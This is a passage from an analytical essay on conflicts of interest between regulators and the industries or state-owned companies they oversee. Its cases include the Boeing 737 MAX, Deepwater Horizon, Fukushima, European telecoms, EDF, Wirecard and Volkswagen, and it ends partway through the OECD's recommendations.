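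The most detailed account of how the checks failed is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. The staff found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software switched on by mistake, and had described the result as catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed a response within four seconds. Some Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but nobody told the agency. In other cases, a representative raised a concern within Boeing but did not pass it on to the FAA. The staff also described FAA managers overruling their own specialists at Boeing's request. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists "conflicted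 representation" among the report's main factors. Each representative was supposed to protect the public while working for a company that wanted the plane finished on time. Deleting "promote" from the FAA's duties did not affect that conflict, because it arose inside Boeing.

Congress also kept pressing the FAA to move faster. On 5 October 2018, 24 days before the Lion Air crash, President Trump signed a law that pushed the agency to delegate more. After the crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It warned pilots but let the plane keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. It grounded the MAX in March 2019, after China, the European Union and others had done so.

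The House investigators worked for one party. An expert panel appointed by the Transportation Department was much less critical of the FAA, concluding in January 2020 that the certification system was effective overall and that delegation was an essential part of it. Flying had also become far safer since 1996. Between February 2009 and January 2025 the United States had no airliner crash with heavy loss of life. Part of the reason may be that minor incidents are frequent in aviation, which makes safety easier to measure. Airlines also shared their data with the FAA voluntarily, and they might have shared less with a regulator they saw as an opponent.

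In December 2020 Congress went further than it had in 1996. It required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical systems, gave the FAA a say over who could represent it at a company, and set fines for supervisors who put undue pressure on those representatives. A door panel still blew off a MAX in January 2024, because workers at Boeing's factory had not replaced the bolts that held it in place, though nobody died. The FAA then limited Boeing to 38 new MAX aircraft a month, and raised the cap to 42 in October 2025. The cap restricted the growth of the country's only maker of large airliners, and the FAA needed no further change to its mandate to impose it.

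### Offshore oil: three bodies in one department

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) was meant to fix a problem with separate agencies. Until 1982 the Interior Department's Bureau of Land Management sold offshore drilling leases, while its Geological Survey supervised the leases and collected royalties. A House committee complained that this division caused "neglect, duplication, and turf wars". An official commission estimated that the government was losing several hundred million dollars a year, partly because companies were taking oil without reporting it. James Watt, the interior secretary, combined leasing, royalty collection and safety inspection in the new MMS. Carrigan notes that even a *Time* article highly critical of Watt called his reform of the lease payments sensible.

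On 20 April 2010 gas rose up a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Eleven workers died, and the well released about 4.9 million barrels of oil. Earlier that day the crew had misread a pressure test of the cement that sealed the well. The Minerals Management Service (MMS) had no rule requiring that test. It had first proposed compulsory safety management systems in 1991, but relied on a voluntary scheme after the industry objected. A presidential commission blamed the blowout on mistakes by BP and its contractors, and found that the regulators lacked the authority, money and technical expertise to prevent them.

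Ken Salazar, the interior secretary, announced on 19 May that he would break up MMS. Royalty collection moved to a new revenue office in October 2010. A year later leasing went to the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management and inspection to the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement. All three bodies still answered to the interior secretary. In January 2011 the presidential commission recommended a more independent safety authority, whose head would serve a fixed term and be protected from political interference, but Congress did not create one.

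It is hard to credit the split with the reforms that followed. The first important new rules, on well design and compulsory safety management, came out in autumn 2010, when an interim agency still handled both leasing and inspection. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the safety bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement. The bureau tightened its well-control rules that year, then relaxed about a fifth of them in 2019 under a president who wanted more drilling. There has been no comparable spill since 2010, but there was also none in the previous 28 years, under MMS.

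### Did MMS's structure cause the spill?

Critics of MMS claimed that collecting royalties made the agency reluctant to restrict drilling, because less drilling meant less money. Carrigan finds little support for this. Royalty staff worked mainly near Denver and offshore staff mainly around New Orleans. In 2008 Colorado had 56% of the agency's accounting and budget staff and 5% of its engineers and investigators, while Louisiana had 0.4% and 69%. Carrigan also argues that if MMS had been sacrificing safety for revenue, its revenue work should have been going well, yet most of the criticism from Congress and its auditors concerned royalty collection.

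Critics also objected that Congress let MMS fund part of its budget from rents on oil leases. Carrigan answers that companies paid those rents only on leases that were not yet producing, so refusing a drilling permit would have kept the rent coming in. Congress also set in advance how much MMS could keep, at a level well below the total increase in rents.

The other accusation is that MMS's offshore division encouraged drilling while regulating it, and Carrigan accepts that the conditions for a conflict existed. Watt had put the leasing, resource and safety staff close together so that they would cooperate. But Carrigan argues that this explains only how one of the division's jobs could suffer, and that politics explains why safety was the one that did. In 1995 Congress cut royalties on deep-water oil, which led to record lease sales in 1997 and 1998. In 2006 it told MMS to offer more than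 eight million acres of the Gulf within a year. From the mid-1990s until the spill, Congress held no hearings focused on offshore regulation. Public opinion moved the same way. In 1991, Americans who told Gallup they put the environment ahead of economic growth outnumbered those who chose growth by about four to one, but by early 2010 slightly more chose growth.

Carrigan doubts that a regulator with only one job would have acted very differently under this pressure. He suggests that critics would have called it a rogue agency if it had resisted. He doesn't claim that MMS regulated well, and he warns that its low spill figures before 2010 could have hidden the risk of a rare disaster.

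Carrigan may underestimate what a separate regulator could have done, though. The head of a separate inspectorate could have told Congress publicly that deep-water drilling was advancing faster than the rules governing it, whereas the safety staff at MMS worked for managers who also had leases to sell. Carrigan accepts that a split could help if it shielded officials from political pressure, but Salazar's split gave them little protection because the same secretary supervised both the leasing staff and the rig inspectors.

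A Cato Institute review of the published book also complicates his account of the money. Congress almost abolished MMS a little over a decade after Watt created it, and the reviewer thinks that rising revenue helped secure its future. Officials in Louisiana could know that their agency's survival depended on royalties without handling the money themselves.

### Putting the offshore agency back together

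On 10 July 2026 the interior secretary, Doug Burgum, merged the leasing and safety bureaus into a new Marine Minerals Administration. His order, the Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, argues that the separate bureaus duplicated management, computer systems and support staff, even though their regional offices were in the same cities. It attributes the Deepwater Horizon disaster mainly to failures by companies and notes that the safety rules written since then remain in force. The department carries out about 12,000 offshore inspections a year. The order also describes the merger as a way to advance the administration's "energy dominance" policy, so promotion is one of its stated purposes.

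Trump tried a similar merger in his first term, according to Oil & Gas 360's *Trump administration to reunite offshore drilling agencies split after Deepwater Horizon spill*. In Holland & Knight's *Shrunken Offshore Energy Regulator Faces an Outsize Challenge* (2026), the energy lawyer Jim Noe denies that pressure from oil companies led to the new merger, which he describes as an efficiency measure discussed ever since the split. Stevenson (2026) reports in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* that Democrats and environmentalists have objected that it reverses key reforms made after the Deepwater Horizon spill.

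Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced the split into separate offshore bureaus eight months before the presidential commission on Deepwater Horizon reported, and the commission's proposal gave the safety regulator more protection than his plan did. The environmental group NRDC's *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster* instead attributes the separate bureaus to the recommendation of an independent commission that had found dangerous conflicts of interest.

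Burgum's order leaves royalty collection in its own office to avoid conflicts of interest. On Carrigan's evidence, this keeps apart the two jobs that interfered with each other least, while the merger reunites leasing and safety, the two most likely to conflict. Carrigan would recognise the argument for the merger, since leasing and safety staff rely on the same knowledge of the seabed and the wells. Much will depend on the barriers between them inside the new body. The order gives the body's director nine months to set "clear internal lines of authority" for enforcement, but does not require safety officials to have a separate budget or protection from dismissal.

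### Japan: a regulator outside the ministry

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. Officials changed posts within the ministry every few years, so an inspector could expect to work for the promoters before long, and few inspectors stayed long enough to become experts. In July 2011 the utility Chubu Electric disclosed that NISA had asked it four years earlier to fill a public meeting with supporters of a plan to use plutonium fuel.

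On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the electricity grid. Less than an hour later a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded most of the backup generators, and three reactors melted down over the following days. More than 150,000 people left their homes. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres could reach the site. It did not strengthen the plant's defences, and it did not tell NISA the figure until four days before the disaster.

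In July 2012 an independent inquiry appointed by the Japanese parliament and led by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a physician, concluded that the accident was man-made and resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It found that NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cause a total loss of power. NISA had also learned of emergency measures that the NRC required of American plants after the September 2001 attacks, but had not told Japanese utilities about them. The inquiry thought those measures might have prevented the accident.

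The inquiry described NISA as captured by the utilities, which knew far more than it did. The inquiry also presented evidence about the Nuclear Safety Commission, an advisory body outside the industry ministry that was supposed to double-check NISA's work. In 1993 the commission asked the utilities to draft the justification for not preparing for a long power failure. Its separation from the promoting ministry had not made it willing to challenge the industry. A lack of expertise and authority may have mattered as much as each body's place in government.

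The government's first plan, in August 2011, was to merge NISA with the advisory commission and put the new agency under the Environment Ministry. Opposition parties wanted a more independent regulator, and parliament created the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) in September 2012. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners to five-year terms with parliament's consent. The NRA is attached to the Environment Ministry for administrative purposes, but the minister cannot direct its decisions.

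Parliament also tried to change the incentives of ordinary staff. Under the "no-return rule", officials who join the NRA's secretariat may not transfer back to bodies that promote nuclear energy, though the law allowed exceptions for the first five years. Most of the original staff came from NISA, so the rule could not remove old habits, but inspectors no longer had to please the industry ministry's nuclear offices as a possible future employer. The NRA also absorbed an organisation of technical experts in 2014. It holds most of its meetings on reactor reviews in public.

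The NRA's new standards took effect in July 2013 and applied to existing reactors as well as new ones. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident, and the owners chose to retire many of the older ones. By the end of 2024 the NRA had approved 17 for restart, and 14 of those had resumed operation. In November 2024 it refused an application for the first time, because the owner of Tsuruga 2 could not rule out an active fault beneath the reactor. Earlier, the NRA had barred TEPCO from moving fuel at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant for more than two and a half years because of security failures. In 2015 it told the government to find a new operator for Monju, a breeder reactor run by a state agency, but the government closed the reactor instead.

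Separation has probably contributed to this firmness, but it is not the only cause. The NRA also had stronger legal powers than NISA, and it began work when most Japanese people distrusted nuclear power. Its caution has been expensive, because Japan burned more imported gas and coal while reactors were under review. Officials expected reviews to take about six months, but the review of the Tomari 3 reactor in Hokkaido took twelve years. Some of the delay came from utilities that submitted poor geological evidence, and some from local governors and courts. In 2016 a judge ordered a reactor to shut down even though the NRA had approved it.

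Politicians who want more nuclear power have also found ways around the NRA's independence. In 2014, when the term of a seismologist whom the utilities considered too strict ended, the government appointed a commissioner, Satoru Tanaka, who had accepted money from nuclear companies. In 2023 parliament moved the limit on how long reactors may run from the NRA's law to one that the industry ministry administers, and let owners exclude the years when a reactor was shut down from that limit. The NRA still checks the safety of ageing reactors. Its commissioners accepted the change by four votes to one. The dissenter, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, objected that neither new science nor safety had prompted it. NRA staff had discussed the plan privately with the industry ministry before the commissioners took it up in public. The no-return rule did not prevent such meetings, because it only restricts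 where officials may work.

### Carrigan's comparison of 144 agencies

Three disasters cannot show whether combined regulators usually do worse, because people remember the agencies that failed. Carrigan therefore looked at nearly the whole US federal government. Between 2002 and 2008 the president's budget office, working with the agencies, graded about a thousand federal programmes. Carrigan used only the part of each grade that measured results against the programme's goals. He averaged these results for each agency, giving larger programmes more weight, and compared agencies that only regulated, agencies that did not regulate, and agencies that did both. He also used a survey that asked federal employees whether they knew how their work related to their agency's goals.

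| Type of agency | Number | Average result (0–100) | Staff who strongly agreed that they knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 | 31.9% |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 | 32.3% |
| Does both | 38 | 47.9 | 29.1% |

The combined agencies scored about nine points lower than the rest, a gap that chance would produce less than 2% of the time. The gap was about nine and a half points after Carrigan controlled for either an agency's budget and political leaning or the department it belonged to. Mixing other kinds of work, such as research and grants, usually did not lower an agency's score significantly, except when the work involved federal employees providing services directly.

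Carrigan concedes to advocates of separation that combined regulators perform worse, and that confusion about goals is one of the reasons. But it is a small one. The performance gap shrinks by only 14% when he adds the survey answers to his calculation.

He also denies that regulation suffers more than the combined agencies' other work. Within these agencies, regulatory programmes scored almost the same as the others, 49.0 against 48.2. The multitask model predicts that agencies will neglect safety to pursue growth when growth is easier to measure. If these agencies were doing so, their regulatory programmes should have scored lower than the others.

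The scores are not a direct test of that prediction, however, because they measure whether a programme met its goals, not how demanding the goals were. An agency that favoured growth could set itself modest safety goals and meet them all. The Cato Institute's reviewer makes a related point, that a heavy-handed regulator could score well while destroying an industry. Officials in a Republican White House also gave noticeably higher scores to agencies with a conservative reputation, although Carrigan allows for this in his calculations.

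Another problem is that few of the 38 combined agencies promoted the industry they regulated. Many collected taxes, made grants or provided services, which may not conflict with regulation. Carrigan's later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, is more relevant. It finds that agencies with many programmes struggle largely because they have to take conflicting stances towards the same people or organisations. An agency that must both help and restrain the same oil companies fits that description, so this finding supports separation more than the original scores do.

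Neither study shows that splitting a weak agency would improve it. Carrigan's main objection to splitting agencies is that people then stop cooperating, and MMS is a small-scale example. The separation between its two divisions stopped royalty collectors from influencing safety inspectors, but it also made it harder for the collectors to get production data from the offshore staff. In December 2007 an official review of royalty collection recommended joint teams and compatible computer systems. Salazar put the two groups in different agencies less than three years later.

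## What happens when the state owns or champions the company it regulates?

Boeing, BP and TEPCO were private companies when their disasters happened, so those cases cannot show how regulators treat state-owned companies. The best measurements of ownership's effect come from American environmental law, which sets the same standards for public and private facilities doing the same work.

### Public and private facilities under the same rules

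Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared how public and private facilities complied with two federal laws. For the Clean Air Act, they studied 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. They chose these types because their public and private facilities do much the same things, unlike a city incinerator and a private aluminium smelter. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they studied 4,277 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned about 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities.

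These differences remained after accounting for each facility's size, its record the year before, its state, and local poverty, income and unemployment.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Clearly more than chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Air: breaking any rule during the year | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Air: serious, often persistent violation | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Water: violations of health standards | 14% more | Yes |
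| Water: failures to test or report | 29% more | Yes |
| Air: any sanction after a violation | 1% less likely | No |
| Air: a fine after a violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Water: formal enforcement after a violation | 3% less likely | No |

The percentages make some of the gaps look larger than they are. Just over 5% of the power plants and hospitals had a serious air violation in a given year, and public ownership added about one percentage point. The testing and reporting failures are the most informative result for water, because a utility can breach a health standard because of river conditions it can't control, but a missed test is usually the managers' fault.

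Konisky and Teodoro argue that the gaps arise because public and private managers face different costs. Suppose a new filter costs a utility $10 million, and the fine for not having one is $20 million. A private utility with a 60% chance of paying the fine expects to lose $12 million, so it buys the filter. A city utility must first persuade the council to raise water bills, and its managers might count that political trouble as another $3 million. If the city's allies can often get fines overturned, the utility's chance of paying may be only 40%. Buying the filter then costs $13 million by the managers' count, while the expected fine is $8 million, so they don't buy it. The regulator would have to raise the fine above $32.5 million to change that decision, and the residents whose water the regulator is trying to protect would pay.

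The regulator also has less reason to punish a public body. It risks losing an appeal, it may depend on the body's services, and its staff may sympathise with fellow public servants. It also can't credibly threaten to close the body. Konisky and Teodoro point out that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could hardly shut down the US Navy.

The statistics fit this account but don't test it directly, because the data don't record political pressure or successful appeals. Public operators may also inherit harder jobs, such as old pipes that no company wants to buy. When Konisky and Teodoro extended the air comparison to every large facility, public ones still did worse, but the gap was small enough to be due to chance. An earlier study of water utilities, by Wallsten and Kosec, concluded that ownership made little difference, although Konisky and Teodoro read its figures as broadly consistent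 with their own.

The study is also mostly about local government. Cities and counties owned 302 of the 346 public power plants, and the federal government owned 15. A federal regulator that fines a city does not reduce its own government's income, so the study is probably weak evidence of how a treasury's interest in dividends affects regulation. Konisky warned against simplistic conclusions in Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015). The paper's possible remedies point in different directions and include subsidies to help public bodies comply, tougher enforcement and privatisation.

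### The EPA against the Tennessee Valley Authority

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company created in 1933, is the usual example of a federal body resisting a federal regulator. It owned the Browns Ferry plant at the time of the 1975 fire. Later in the 1970s, it lost a long legal fight over a dam at Tellico, Tennessee, that threatened an endangered fish, and then got Congress to exempt the dam from the law.

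TVA also burned a great deal of coal. In the early 1970s it preferred to build tall chimneys, which spread sulphur dioxide over a wider area, rather than install equipment to remove the gas. When Kentucky tried to make TVA's plants apply for state pollution permits, the Supreme Court ruled in *Hancock v. Train* (1976) that Congress had not clearly required federal facilities to do so. Congress changed the law the next year. Citizens' groups and states then sued, and TVA agreed to a large clean-up in 1978, after President Carter appointed a new chairman. In his book on the dispute, which Konisky and Teodoro cite, Robert Durant finds that TVA resisted the law more readily than a private company would have, but he is still optimistic that government can regulate itself.

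The second fight began in November 1999, when the EPA concluded that many utilities had rebuilt old coal plants without adding the modern pollution controls the law required. The Justice Department sued seven private utility companies in federal court. It did not sue TVA, because one part of the executive branch does not normally sue another. The EPA instead issued TVA an order covering nine of its plants, and the EPA's internal appeals board upheld most of it.

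TVA, which has its own lawyers and the power to go to court, challenged the order. The Justice Department argued that the dispute belonged inside the executive branch, but in 2002 a federal appeals court let TVA proceed. The following year the court ruled that the EPA could not enforce such orders without first proving a violation before a judge, and no government lawyer was willing to bring that case. Environmental groups and the state of North Carolina brought their own cases. In 2011 TVA settled with the EPA, four states and three environmental groups. It agreed to close 18 of its 59 coal units, spend an estimated $3 billion to $5 billion on pollution controls and pay a $10 million penalty.

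Federal ownership made enforcement more awkward, but its effect on the outcome is less clear. American Electric Power, one of the private companies sued in 1999, settled in 2007 for a $15 million penalty and about $4.6 billion of pollution controls. Alabama Power, also private, did not settle until 2015. Without lawsuits from outside the federal government, though, TVA would have had little reason to settle.

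### How telecoms separated owners from regulators

Governments that opened their telephone markets in the 1990s had a conflict of interest. A new phone company had to pay the established operator to complete calls to that operator's customers, and in almost every country the established operator was a state monopoly. A high connection charge would protect the state's company, and the ministry that set the charge usually also ran the company. Digital Regulation Platform's *Regulatory independence* (2020) adds that ministry officials were often friends or former colleagues of the people running the network, which alone could put off a potential competitor.

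Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) addressed this problem in a set of principles called the Reference Paper. The text in the WTO's *Negotiating Group on Basic Telecommunications* (1996) requires a regulator to be "separate from, and not accountable to, any supplier of basic telecommunications services", and to treat all companies impartially. According to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, about 63 of the 69 governments in the 1997 WTO telecoms agreement accepted the paper in whole or in part. The ITU counted 12 countries with a national telecoms regulator in 1990 and 101 by the end of 2000.

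The WTO's Reference Paper on telecommunications requires regulators to be separate from the companies they regulate, but not from a government that owns those companies. China accepted these rules when it joined the WTO in 2001. One Chinese ministry regulates the main telecom operators, another state body holds their shares, and both answer to the same leadership.

Article 6 of the 2018 European Electronic Communications Code, *Independence of national regulatory and other competent authorities*, requires governments that still own or control a telecoms company to ensure "effective structural separation" between regulating the industry and any activity connected with that ownership. They must also give the regulator enough money, staff and technical capacity. EU law has contained almost the same separation rule since 2002. The rule could change, because in January 2026 the European Commission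 proposed a Digital Networks Act that would repeal and replace significant parts of EU telecoms law, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Digital networks act legislation* (2026).

In *A Study of Interconnect Rates in EU Telecommunications*, Edwards and Waverman (2006) tested whether a regulator's independence offsets the effect of state ownership. They collected the per-minute charges for a local connection in the 15 countries then in the EU, from 1997 to 2003. The charges averaged 1.07 eurocents and ranged from 0.44 to 6.58. They also scored each regulator's independence from 0 to 12, with up to one point for each of twelve features, such as fixed terms for its leaders, income from fees instead of the state budget, a role for parliament in appointments, and enough staff. The average score was about 6.5.

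Their preferred estimate of how much state ownership adds to the charge, in eurocents per minute, is:

extra charge = state's share of the operator × (1.757 − 0.199 × independence score)

At the average independence score, a wholly state-owned operator received about 0.46 eurocents a minute more than a private one would have, or more than 40% of the average charge. Each additional protection for the regulator reduced this advantage by about 0.2 eurocents, so the advantage disappeared at a score of about 8.8. A second method, designed to allow for other influences on both independence and prices, gave a score of about 7.6. When the operator was fully private, the regulator's independence had little or no effect on the charge, presumably because ministers no longer had a reason to push it up.

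Governments with large stakes in their telecom operators most needed independent regulators, but their regulators were not especially independent. In 2003 only the regulators in Italy and Portugal scored above 8.8 for independence. Italy's government held 3.5% of its operator and Portugal's held none. The French state held 59% of France Télécom, and its regulator scored 6.5. Belgium held 50% of its operator and its regulator scored 4.5, while Luxembourg held 100% and its regulator scored 5.5. By the formula, Luxembourg's operator would have received about two-thirds of a eurocent extra per minute.

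These estimates rest on 101 observations from 15 fairly similar countries, and the score counts formal rules rather than how regulators behaved. It only weakly matched the European Commission's published concerns about regulators' independence. A country where ministers already leave the regulator alone may not write the rule down. The evidence also concerns prices, which competitors constantly check and complain about. A safety regulator's leniency is harder to spot, so formal independence may achieve less in safety regulation.

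A government can also get around an independent regulator by passing a law. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, sits within a ministry, but the Digital Regulation Platform reports that the ministry neither approves nor reviews its decisions. In 2007, when the German state still held about a third of Deutsche Telekom, parliament passed an amendment that in effect exempted the company's new high-speed network from the duty to give competitors access. The regulator could not overturn the law itself, but the European Commission, which had no stake in the company, took Germany to court. In 2009 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Germany had unlawfully limited the regulator's discretion.

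### EDF and the French nuclear regulator

In 2016 the French state owned about 85% of Électricité de France (EDF), which ran all 58 of the country's reactors. It also controlled Areva, which built reactors and made many of their heaviest parts at its Creusot forge in Burgundy.

In late 2014 Areva reported a fault in the steel of the reactor vessel for EDF's new plant at Flamanville, in Normandy. The specification allowed at most 0.22% carbon, and tests on a similar part had found about 0.30%. Too much carbon makes it easier for cracks to spread through steel. The French regulator, the Nuclear Safety Authority (ASN), published the finding in April 2015 and asked EDF to look for the same fault in its working reactors. EDF found that 18 of them might have it in their steam generators, which pass heat from the reactor's water to the water that drives the turbines.

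On 18 October 2016 ASN ordered EDF to check five of these reactors within three months instead of at their next planned shutdowns, so EDF had to take them off line just before winter. Other reactors were already down for inspection or routine maintenance, and for a time that autumn about a third of the French fleet was not producing. Wholesale electricity prices jumped, the grid operator warned of tight supplies, and EDF cut its profit forecast. Most of the affected reactors returned to service that winter after ASN accepted the results. In September 2017 ASN made EDF shut all four reactors at Tricastin, in the Rhône valley, because an earthquake might breach a canal bank and flood the site.

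ASN's legal position helped. Until 2006 the nuclear inspectorate was a directorate under government ministers. A law passed that year made it an independent authority with five commissioners, who serve non-renewable six-year terms. The president of the republic chooses three of them, and the heads of the two houses of parliament one each. The government cannot dismiss them for an unwelcome decision. ASN can order inspections and suspend a reactor's operation, and it had a separate institute of technical experts to check EDF's calculations.

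The type of fault also mattered. ASN had measurements that exceeded a specified limit, so it did not have to argue that a remote danger justified the cost of an early shutdown. The US regulator's staff only suspected cracks when they let Davis-Besse run until February 2002. France could also import electricity from its neighbours. And President Hollande's government had committed to reducing nuclear power's share of the country's electricity, so in 2016 the state, as owner, was less eager to promote the industry than it had been under earlier governments.

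ASN's record in the same affair also has weaknesses. Areva's review of the Creusot forge found irregular or falsified manufacturing records going back decades, which ASN's inspectors had missed. Flamanville put the regulator under heavier pressure than the working reactors did, because in January 2017 the European Commission approved a €4.5 billion state rescue of Areva on the condition that ASN cleared the reactor vessel. ASN cleared it that October but required EDF to replace its lid by the end of 2024. ASN had first demanded a large programme of tests, and its technical advisers supported the decision. But the vessel was already in place, and rejecting it could have ended the project and blocked the rescue.

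In 2022 President Macron announced plans for at least six new reactors in France. On 1 January 2025 the government merged ASN with its expert institute, saying this would speed up decisions. Many of the institute's staff objected that the merger would weaken the separation between those who assess a risk and those who decide whether to accept it.

### Wirecard: a champion without state shares

Wirecard, a payments company near Munich, joined Germany's main share index in September 2018, replacing Commerzbank, a bank more than a century old. Germany had few large technology companies, and politicians were pleased to have one. The state held no shares in Wirecard, although a subsidiary of the state development bank KfW lent it €100 million.

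On 30 January 2019 the *Financial Times* reported suspicions of false accounting at Wirecard's Singapore office, and the share price fell sharply. On 18 February the financial regulator, BaFin, banned new short positions (bets that the price will fall) in the company for two months. It had never done this for a single company before. BaFin said the company's importance and the fall in its share price threatened confidence in the market. In April it filed a criminal complaint against several people, including two of the newspaper's journalists, for suspected market manipulation.

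The reporting was right. In June 2020 Wirecard's auditors refused to approve its accounts because they could not find €1.9 billion that the company claimed to hold in Asian banks. The money probably didn't exist. Wirecard filed for insolvency a week later. Munich prosecutors dropped their investigation of the journalists that September. Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, went on trial in December 2022 and denies wrongdoing.

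BaFin was not independent of the finance ministry, which oversaw it and could direct it. A November 2020 review by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, found that BaFin reported to the ministry often and in detail, sometimes before acting, which increased the risk of political influence. ESMA did not find that the ministry had ordered BaFin to protect Wirecard. The review also found that BaFin did not know enough about its employees' shareholdings. Some staff had been trading Wirecard shares, which gave them a private interest in the company.

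The government supported Wirecard even after the newspaper's reports. In September 2019, while BaFin's complaint was open, Chancellor Merkel raised Wirecard's planned purchase of a Chinese payments company on a visit to Beijing. She later told a parliamentary inquiry that she had seen no reason at the time to suspect serious irregularities. BaFin may have made its decisions on the same assumption that a leading German company was the victim.

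BaFin also had reasons to be suspicious of the critics. Investors betting against Wirecard's shares had attacked the company in 2008 and 2016, and German authorities had investigated some of them. Before the ban, Munich prosecutors passed on a warning from Wirecard that another attack was planned. ESMA also approved the ban in 2019, although it had no German champion to defend.

BaFin had limited power to investigate company accounts. A small private body, the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel, had the first right to examine listed companies' accounts, and BaFin could order an inquiry itself only if the panel failed or the company refused to cooperate. BaFin asked the panel to look at Wirecard in February 2019 and then waited for more than a year. It directly supervised Wirecard's bank but treated the parent as a technology company. ESMA thought that BaFin could have taken over the case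 earlier, so its limited powers don't excuse the wait or explain why it used the powers it had against Wirecard's critics. Germany has since abolished the panel's role and given BaFin the power to investigate accounts directly.

### Volkswagen: the part-owner and the foreign regulator

The German state of Lower Saxony, where Volkswagen has its headquarters, holds 20% of the company's votes. A special law from 1960 lets a shareholder of that size block major decisions, and the state's premier sits on the supervisory board.

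Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected official emissions tests and switched the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by measuring exhaust on the road. California's regulator and the EPA spent more than a year asking Volkswagen to explain it. The company admitted using the software in September 2015, after the regulators threatened not to certify its 2016 models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, including some 480,000 in the United States.

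Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 and paid $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. Compensation, repairs and other settlements took its American costs above $20 billion. Germany's vehicle authority, the KBA, which answers to the federal transport ministry, ordered a recall of 2.4 million cars but imposed no fine. Prosecutors in Braunschweig, Lower Saxony, fined the company €1 billion in 2018. The money went into the budget of Lower Saxony, which also bore part of the loss as a Volkswagen shareholder.

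Lower Saxony's stake in Volkswagen created a clear conflict of interest. In October 2015 the premier, Stephan Weil, had his office send the company a draft of his speech to the state parliament about the emissions scandal. He said Volkswagen had checked the facts and legal risks, and that his criticism of the company had stayed in. Critics said a company under investigation should not have been editing a government statement.

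However, Lower Saxony did not regulate car emissions, and the KBA was also lenient towards companies in which no German government held shares. In April 2016 the transport ministry published tests of 53 diesel models, then agreed on voluntary recalls of about 630,000 cars, including Mercedes and Opel models. German carmakers also had support at the top of the federal government. Mary Nichols, who led California's air regulator, recalled Merkel complaining to her in 2010 that the state's nitrogen oxide limits were hurting German manufacturers.

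### Ownership, national pride or weak powers?

Two other carmakers make it possible to separate the effects of state ownership from those of national loyalty. The French state owned about a fifth of Renault. In November 2016, France's consumer fraud office sent its findings on the company's diesel cars to prosecutors, who opened a judicial investigation two months later. Renault denies cheating. Italy owned no part of Fiat Chrysler, but the Italian transport ministry defended the company when German officials accused it of using illegal software. In May 2017, the European Commission opened proceedings against Italy for failing to act.

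| Company | Home state's holding at the time | Could ministers direct the regulator? | What the home authorities did |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDF | About 85% | No | Ordered early shutdowns |
| Renault | About 20% | Yes | Referred the case to prosecutors |
| Volkswagen | 20% of votes, held by Lower Saxony | Yes | Recalled cars, then fined the company through prosecutors |
| Wirecard | None | Yes | Banned short-selling and reported journalists |
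| Fiat Chrysler | None | Yes | Defended the company |

The authorities were firmest with the company that the state owned most of, and most protective of two companies in which it owned nothing. Five scandals are far too few to establish a pattern, but they rule out the simple idea that a government's favour depends on the size of its shareholding. National pride fits the European cases better than ownership does. Independence could also explain why EDF's regulator, ASN, acted differently from the others, although ASN had a more clear-cut fault to deal with than BaFin did.

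European regulators' weaker powers explain much of why Europe and the United States handled diesel cheating differently. A carmaker could get approval from any EU member state, and that approval was valid in all of them. The carmaker also paid the laboratories that tested its cars. EU law banned the cheating software but left penalties to national governments, several of which had not set any. American law allowed a fine of up to $37,500 per car. Since 2020 the European Commission has been able to order recalls itself and fine companies up to €30,000 per car.

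A foreign regulator also has less to lose by punishing a company. Some Germans suspected that the Americans were punishing a competitor, though the United States has penalised its own industry for the same offence. In 1998 the EPA and the Justice Department reached a settlement worth about $1 billion with seven makers of diesel truck engines, including Caterpillar and Cummins. In 2023 Cummins agreed to pay $1.675 billion over emissions software in pickup trucks.

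The best American test of how state ownership affects regulation is General Motors, in which the government took a 61% stake in 2009. Some of the company's cars had an ignition switch that could slip out of position while driving and disable the airbags, a fault that killed at least 124 people. Officials at the federal road safety regulator considered opening an investigation in 2007 and again in 2010, but decided against it both times. The Treasury sold its last shares in December 2013, and the company began its recall two months later. The regulator's failure to investigate was more likely due to its staff misunderstanding how the airbags worked than to government ownership. The timing looks suspicious, but the regulator had first declined to investigate before the government owned any shares.

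### What the OECD recommends

The OECD's guidelines on state-owned enterprises call for a clear separation between the state's role as owner and its role as regulator. They also recommend that:

- one central body, or failing that a coordinating one, exercises the state's rights as a shareholder
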